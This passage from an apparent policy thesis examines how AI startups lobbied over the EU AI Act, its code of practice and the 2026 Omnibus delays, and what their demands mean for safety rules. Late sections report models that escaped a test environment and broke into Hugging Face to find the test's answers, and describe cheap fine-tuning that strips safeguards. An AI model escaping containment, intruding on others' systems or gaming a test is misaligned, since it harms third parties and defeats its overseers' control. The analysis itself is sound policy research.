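Wang asks why two small firms apparently achieved in six months what American companies had failed to achieve in more than a year. The thesis traces the drafts from June 2022 to December 2023 and compares three explanations.

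Wang gives more weight to Mistral and Aleph Alpha's privileged access to their own governments, which could then speak for them in the negotiations, than to their message or tactics. Wang doesn't think their message was better, because American companies had also warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. Both groups also mixed private meetings with public threats. Wang thinks officials probably trusted the European firms more because they competed with the American giants, but admits that the available documents can't show what legislators believed.

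The finding about access is plausible, but its comparison with American companies is weak. Wang found few records of those companies lobbying national governments directly, but meetings with governments often leave no public record, and Meta, for one, had sent governments its own wording for the Act.

Wang's conclusion that "local small and medium-sized enterprises" played a pivotal role is also easy to misread, because it refers to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which make models. Wang sorts companies by size and nationality, but a company's interest in who should bear the duties depends on whether it makes models or buys them. A ten-person European startup that rents a model also fits Wang's description, but it might have preferred the Parliament's text.

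Dust, which builds on other firms' models and sells AI assistants for office work, joined Mistral at a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Its co-founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and watched the state act on it the next. This is evidence of access, but Polu doesn't say what Macron announced in the passage Corporate Europe Observatory quotes. It may have been money for AI companies. If the passage comes from the 15 June post that Wang cites, Polu also wrote it five months before the three governments' paper.

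Most other application-layer companies took part only through associations, which disagreed. DIGITALEUROPE backed the three governments and wanted to "let SMEs apply" foundation models at lower cost. CCIA Europe led 15 associations that claimed to represent developers, deployers and users, and they asked for rules on high-risk applications only. The DIGITAL SME Alliance got the binding duties it wanted for model makers, but not the compulsory outside assessment. It had also asked for lower caps on fines for small companies, which they got, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023).

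In January 2024 the German government still seemed reluctant to approve the deal. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) was somewhat surprised. It criticised parts of the text, including the definition of AI, but warned that failing to pass the Act might do more damage than the Act's flaws. Months of uncertainty could have delayed AI products in conventional industries. Many of the association's members sell to such industries, so it apparently preferred a settled law to another attempt to weaken the Act.

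### Did the legal process filter out what lobbyists wanted?

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which Tallberg and colleagues also used, with the law adopted in 2024. Demands about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility remained more visible in the Act than broad claims about ethics or innovation. Lake argues that officials can turn the first kind of demand into enforceable duties, and that this explains the difference better than capture by lobbyists does.

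This is a useful warning against assuming that lobbyists defeated every demand that failed. A startup's request for "innovation-friendly rules" is too vague to write into law, unlike a request for a lower cap on fines. But this filter explains little about the fight over foundation models, because the three governments' plan mostly meant leaving duties out, which was easy to put into law. Lake also compares only the start and end of the process, makes no causal claim about influence, and uses responses that companies wrote more than two years before ChatGPT. The thesis therefore can't rule out successful lobbying in November 2023.

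### Who had access to the drafters of the code

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, argues that the largest companies weakened the code of practice that followed the Act. It relied on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, according to Euronews (2025).

The EU's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting. It invited model makers to separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organisations, including representatives of small and medium-sized businesses, could not attend these workshops. For the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance on an online platform, where other participants voted on them. A startup that builds hiring software on another company's model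 therefore had less say than that company over what the model maker should test.

During this period, Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk for model makers to consider. The drafters moved discrimination to the optional list in the third draft. The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated. The move is weaker evidence that they persuaded the drafters, since others may have wanted it too.

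This change could burden companies that build on models. If a model's maker doesn't check it for discrimination, a startup that uses the model in hiring software has to find any discrimination alone. Civil society groups protested that the draft shifted assessment entirely to companies further down the supply chain.

There was a reasonable case for the separate workshops. The code applies only to makers, who know best which tests they can carry out. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the makers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. But it would have been easy to invite some of the makers' customers. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission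 again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

### The campaign for a pause in 2025

Application-layer companies were more visible in the summer of 2025, when the first duties for model makers were about to begin. On 30 June, close to 30 founders, executives and investors called for a pause in the Act's rollout in a letter. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, had started drafting it the week before. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had just asked the EU to freeze the rules.

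The signatories included leaders of Lovable, whose users build software by describing it, and Legora, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Both companies rely heavily on other firms' models. Synthesia, which makes AI video and also trains models, signed too, as did the head of the scooter company Voi and several investors. Though mixed, the group represented the application layer much better than Mistral and Aleph Alpha had.

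Julia Elf, who runs a new company with Schildt, told Sifted that large companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff while startups might move elsewhere. Synthesia's head of policy, Alexandru Voica, worried that each member state would enforce the rules differently. A pause would have helped prevent this only if the EU had used it to agree on common guidance.

Larger companies followed on 3 July. More than 45 members of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of over 120 industrial companies and AI developers, asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop". According to Silicon Canals (2025), they wanted the pause to cover the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The signatories included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa, which mostly use AI, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which make models.

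Mistral's signature was a little surprising, because Mensch had said in March that the regulation wasn't Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He may have changed his mind when the code of practice missed its May deadline, or Mistral may have seen no harm in asking. Andrulis of Aleph Alpha had welcomed plans by Germany's incoming coalition to revise the Act, telling Sifted that he was "always cheering for the reduction of friction and complexity".

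### What the EU postponed

The Commission didn't offer a general pause in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. It published the code of practice on 10 July, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. In November the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

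| Duties | Original start | With the two-year pause | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

The campaigners had asked for a 24-month delay for all systems and models. They got 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for systems inside products, and none for models. DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that models already on the market had a two-year grace period, so their makers had until August 2027 to comply. A further delay would mainly have helped makers of new models.

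The postponement could save a startup with hiring software about €95,000 over 16 months, if it needs a quality management system only because of the Act. CEPS estimates that maintaining one costs €71,400 a year. The startup could also put off the much larger cost of setting the system up. White & Case says the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work required.

The startup may also lose from the postponement. The rule requiring its model supplier to agree in writing on what information to provide is in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so it presumably starts later too.

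### Why the rules for models kept their date

The simplest reading is that companies can influence the rules for applications but not for frontier models. Many companies, including banks, hospitals and carmakers, sell or use high-risk systems, and such companies exist in every member state. Few companies make the most capable models, and most of those are American. Politicians therefore had more to gain from helping companies that sell or use high-risk systems.

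Some of the difference is due to timing rather than influence. The larger companies published their letter 30 days before the duties for general-purpose models began. Changing a date in the Act requires new legislation, and the Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force even though the EU fast-tracked it. It took effect six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems. The EU could not have passed a similar law for general-purpose models by August 2025, although the Commission could have promised not to enforce the duties for a while.

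Unfinished standards are an even better explanation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had indicated that she would consider a delay only if the code of practice was not ready in time, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The code was late but came out before the deadline. For high-risk systems, most of the technical standards were unfinished in late 2025. Officials could have reached both results without any lobbying, by asking in each case whether companies had the tools to comply.

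American pressure doesn't explain the pattern well. The American government had sent the Commission a letter criticising the code, and Google and Meta had cast doubt on whether they would sign it. If such pressure had been decisive, the duties for models would have changed first. Instead, the Omnibus gave the AI Office more power, including over some products that model makers sell themselves.

Model makers may also have had less need for a delay by then. Corporate Europe Observatory found that obligations in the second draft of the code had often become encouragements in the third. A maker that has softened a rule has less reason to fight over its start date. Counting postponed deadlines leaves out this kind of success.

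Missing standards are a reason to delay the rules, but they don't explain why the Omnibus also made permanent changes. The EU extended simpler documentation and lower penalties to some mid-sized companies, and weakened the duty to train staff in AI. Systems that only assist users or improve performance no longer count automatically as safety components if their failure creates no danger. That will take some products out of the high-risk category.

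These permanent changes are the most likely sign that business lobbying worked, and they benefit companies that sell or use AI products more than companies that train models. But they can't be attributed to startups alone, because the Commission had already committed to cutting regulation to improve competitiveness, and large manufacturers had asked for much the same relief.

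## Do these companies' demands weaken or strengthen safety rules?

Companies that build on foundation models mostly ask for more information about those models and fewer compulsory checks on their makers. More information would help prevent ordinary product failures, such as a note-taking tool inventing a patient's symptoms, but fewer checks would mainly raise the risk of severe harm, such as someone using a model to start a pandemic. Companies that build on the models have strong commercial reasons to prevent product failures but weak ones to prevent pandemics.

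### Who benefits when a model is safer

A faulty product costs a startup money through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra month of testing costs each of 1,000 startups $50,000 in delayed sales. If the testing removes a 10% chance of a fault that would cost each startup $1 million, it saves each one $100,000 on average. That is more than the delay costs, so each startup should want the test.

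Suppose instead that the test reduces the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000. That is worth $100 million to the world and costs the startups $50 million in total, so the test is worthwhile. But a startup worth $20 million can't lose more than that in a pandemic, so its expected gain from the test is at most $2,000, and it would lose $50,000 in sales. All 1,000 startups would therefore have a good commercial reason to oppose the test.

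Small companies also gain from exemptions. Exempting a startup that only rents a model barely reduces public safety, because the startup could do little about the model's dangerous abilities. An exemption reduces safety more when a small company trains or heavily modifies a powerful model.

Companies with similar commercial interests can take opposite positions, though. Notion (2024), which sells productivity software built on other companies' models, wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047 the day after Wiener's last large set of amendments. In a published debate, its co-founder Simon Last argued that the bill would let younger companies thrive "while prioritizing public safety" (Last and Lekas, 2024). But leaders of Zapier, Hex and Sourcegraph, which also sell software with AI features, signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*.

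Some opponents of SB 1047 thought AI models posed no severe risk. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, an investor, called legislators' safety concerns "entirely non-existent" and compared models to databases. He wanted legislators to focus on security against familiar attacks, such as phishing. His view of the risk was easier to believe in 2024 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

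### Five rules compared

Two groups have commented in detail on drafts of the EU's code of practice. ACT (2024) responded to the first draft measure by measure. *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, by the nonprofit appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers the third draft from the viewpoint of the startups and small companies the institute trains. Neither group is an application-layer company, and ACT has relied heavily on Apple's money, so their positions are only a rough guide to what such companies want.

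| Rule | Cost to an application-layer company | Benefit to it | Position on record | Effect of that position on protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Almost none | A way to compare suppliers | ACT accepts them for foreseeable harms from intended uses | Weaker against deliberate misuse |
| Incident reports | Staff time and new contract terms | Early warning, if the news reaches customers | Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full logs of one incident | Stronger |
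| Outside audits | Perhaps slightly higher prices | Evidence it couldn't gather itself | DIGITAL SME wanted outside assessment of the largest models; ACT opposed compulsory audits | Stronger under DIGITAL SME's plan, weaker under ACT's |
| Testing before release | Later access to new models | Fewer faults in its product | Notion backed a bill that required it; leaders of Zapier, Hex and Sourcegraph opposed the bill | Stronger or weaker, depending on the company |
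| Duties on modifiers | Its own testing and paperwork | Clearer responsibilities | The appliedAI Institute wants them only for new, significant risks | Little change, if regulators can identify those risks |

### Foreseeable harms from intended uses

ACT supported written safety frameworks but wanted makers to assess only foreseeable risks related to a model's intended uses. It saw no public interest in covering "hypothetical or unlikely edge use cases".

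This limit is sensible for a tool that summarises meetings, because the developer can list most of what might go wrong. For a frontier model, it could exclude the harms the rules are meant to prevent, as a test like Colorado's would. A regulator might read "related" broadly enough to include predictable misuse, but a model maker's lawyers would argue for the narrower reading.

ACT also wanted to delete a measure that asked makers to state in advance when they would not go ahead with a model. It objected that nobody could list every such condition without predicting the future. A complete list is impossible for that reason, but a maker could still name a few conditions, such as the model giving a novice working instructions for making a pathogen.

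The appliedAI Institute had nearly the opposite complaint, that the draft put "existential" risks ahead of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This matters in practice to the institute's audience because the same draft made checks for discrimination optional. A startup that sells hiring software needs those checks, and it gains almost nothing when the model's maker tests whether the model can help someone build bioweapons. The institute's demand would improve protection if model makers added the checks for discrimination, but not if they did less about severe risks in exchange.

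Both groups wanted makers to tell their customers more. ACT asked for documentation that would let companies building on a model judge its quality and performance. The institute wanted those companies to see the model's architecture and how its maker managed data, information the draft reserved for regulators. The institute also complained that risk-management documents would go only to the EU's AI Office. The final code requires makers to share essential information with companies that build on their models, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*.

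### Incidents, audits and tests

The July break-in shows why incident reporting can't rest on contracts alone. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

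Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had no right as a customer to an explanation. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million in computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. American state laws require incidents to be reported to public authorities, so companies that build on AI models would benefit from a further requirement to tell everyone affected. In their main letters against SB 1047, startups didn't object to its 72-hour reporting deadline, which suggests that they would put up little resistance to such a requirement.

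Audits are more contentious. ACT warned that they could be "prohibitively expensive" for small companies and asked the EU to make clear that the code did not require them. But the appliedAI Institute notes that the code's drafters expected its safety section to apply to only 5 to 15 well-resourced companies at any time. Small companies would therefore almost never have needed an audit, and exempting them would have met ACT's concern without also sparing the largest makers.

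ACT accepted independent assessment for higher-risk uses, but it wanted to remove a reference to open-ended red-teaming, in which outside experts look for dangers without a fixed list. Removing it would weaken protection against severe risks, because these experts are the most likely to find a danger that the model's maker never considered.

Companies that build on AI models have little reason to defend extensive testing for catastrophic misuse. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) observe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that preventing such misuse may require this testing, while sharing up-to-date information along the supply chain may prevent accidental harm. ACT asked for the information and resisted much of the compulsory testing.

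### What customers pay for

Customers can sometimes get safer models without any law, because suppliers compete for their business. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies for a16z, an investor in OpenAI. In the survey, 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year before. A supplier that refuses to answer a bank's questions could therefore lose the bank to a rival. A seven-person startup has less bargaining power, and Wang and colleagues also found that switching was becoming more costly.

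Security is the customer demand that best fits with protection against severe harm. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), which covered 306 senior executives, found that organisations prioritised security and integration when planning AI systems. In the a16z survey, over a third of companies preferred closed models, partly for data security. Better protection of customers' data may also make a model's weights harder to steal, though a thief might reach them by another route.

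Most of the evidence on willingness to pay is about performance. More than two-thirds of buyers in a survey reported by Supply Chain Dive would pay extra for AI capabilities, but only if the seller could show value or higher productivity. Nearly half had changed software providers to get better AI features. CFOtech reports that "black box" products frustrate buyers, but it mentions missing evidence of successful projects, not of safety. None of these findings shows customers paying more or waiting longer for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

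The evidence from insurance is slightly better. CSIS cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in the six largest insurance markets, in which more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. However, they were willing to pay for compensation, and insurance prevents harm only if insurers make safer behaviour a condition of cover.

A few insurers consider how companies govern AI. Beazley asks customers structured questions about this before it covers them, and IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports early signs that other insurers weigh a company's AI practices. A startup that must answer such questions has a new reason to ask its AI supplier how the supplier tested the model. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that insurers also reward good testing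 and records with lower premiums.

In 2026, however, most of the American insurance market was moving away from covering AI damage. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. One policy that does cover AI, from AXA XL, applies to companies that run their own generative models but not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so many application-layer companies could not benefit from it.

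Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while enforcing security requirements inconsistently. CSIS, which discusses the study, argues that AI insurers could do better with shared incident data and independent verification. This is plausible for product failures, which are common enough for insurers to learn from.

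The argument that insurers will push for safety is much less plausible for severe harm. The specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, so an insurer's loss from a trillion-dollar disaster is limited, as a startup's is. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of customers at once, which insurers can't spread in the usual way. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover the largest losses, which would pay victims but wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to prevent the disaster.

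### Companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues examine companies that fine-tune somebody else's model or add tools and other software around it, but not companies that use a model unchanged. A modification can raise the risk by making the model more capable or weakening its safeguards.

Adding capabilities to an existing model costs little compared with training it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the improvements studied raised a model's test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The added capabilities can be dangerous even when the company means well. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic added software that let models carry out complex cyberattacks they had previously failed at.

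Weakening safeguards can be cheaper still, and companies can do it by accident. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Closed models are vulnerable too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as those of the open Llama 2. The problem can also spread between companies. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training, and often without knowing exactly how the supplier changed the model.

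Regulators would struggle to supervise all these companies. Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. Those modifying models range from individuals to multinationals. They may not know enough about the original model to see what their changes have broken, and its maker can't predict every change that thousands of customers might make.

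Williams and colleagues compare three approaches:

- Regulate the modifiers. Officials could then act directly against a dangerous change, but the rules would reach many small companies, some of which might leave the market or ignore them.
- Make the original maker responsible for limiting dangerous changes. It could vet customers, watch what data they use for fine-tuning, or cap how much they may do. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but most of these controls don't work once a maker has published the weights.
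- Pass no new rules, and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. This is cheapest for startups, but careless companies could ignore the guidance and courts mostly act after the harm.

The second approach would give a startup's supplier, which may also be its competitor, a legal reason to inspect the startup's training data and refuse its modifications. A startup might well prefer this approach until it saw those terms in a contract. Williams and colleagues warn that model makers could become too restrictive and gain more power over their customers.

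They recommend voluntary guidance now, and duties on model makers to consider how others might modify their models. They want governments to watch for harm from modified models and to regulate modifiers only if those measures prove insufficient. In March 2025 they found confirmed cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

The paper suggests that if governments did regulate companies that modify models, the rules should cover a company only if it changed an already regulated model. The company must also have knowingly and significantly weakened the safeguards, or have had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. A covered company would register with the authorities and show either that the change was acceptable or that it had controlled the risk.

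This would catch changes that the EU's one-third test misses. If a startup improves a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations by using 1% as many, or 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, it reaches only 3% of the EU threshold. Yet if the change is worth a fivefold increase in training, the model performs on some tasks like one trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Removing safeguards, which people did with some open models for less than $2.50, would use almost none of the computation needed to reach the EU threshold.

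A weakness of the suggested test is that it depends partly on what a company knows. A startup that never checks its fine-tuned model can honestly say it had no reason to suspect a problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends testing safety again after any fine-tuning, if only by spot-checking the most important scenarios. A legislature could require those spot checks without imposing a full safety framework on a seven-person company.

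The appliedAI Institute's position is consistent with this, since it accepted that the code's safety rules should apply to modified models when the changes could introduce "novel significant risks". A demand for narrow duties for companies that modify models therefore need not weaken protection, as long as someone runs the tests that would reveal such risks.

### When regulating only the product backfires

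Startup groups often ask governments to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show how weak rules of this kind can make products less safe. In their game, a developer first builds some safety into a general-purpose model. A specialist, such as a startup, then adds more safety and sells the product, and the two share the revenue.

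In a simplified example of the mechanism, the maker provides safety *m*, and the specialist raises the finished product's safety to *s*. Customers pay 4*s*, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The maker's profit is then 2*s* − *m*<sup>2</sup>, and the specialist's is 2*s* − (*s* − *m*)<sup>2</sup>.

| Minimum safety required by law | Maker provides | Finished product | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
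|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 from the specialist only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 from the maker and 2.2 from the specialist | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

With no law, each company adds one unit of safety because customers pay enough to make it worthwhile. If the law requires only the specialist to bring the product up to 1.8 units, the maker can stop spending on safety, since the specialist must make up the difference. The product is then less safe than with no law, and the specialist loses most of its profit. The product is safest when the law sets minimums for both companies, and both earn more than with no law because each can count on the other to do its part.

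The example holds the revenue split fixed, but in Laufer and colleagues' model the companies bargain over it after they see the law, so a specialist with a strong position could recover some of its loss. The model covers minimum standards, such as the EU's duties for high-risk products, but not the punishment after harm that a16z prefers. Still, it supports DIGITAL SME's view that small product companies do better when their suppliers have duties too.

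The result also depends on customers paying for safety, as they do when it makes a product more reliable. If they pay nothing extra for protection against a pandemic, neither company in the economic model adds any unless the law requires it. A rule on the specialist alone would then leave it to provide all the protection, although the AI model's maker is usually far better able to test the AI model and secure its weights.
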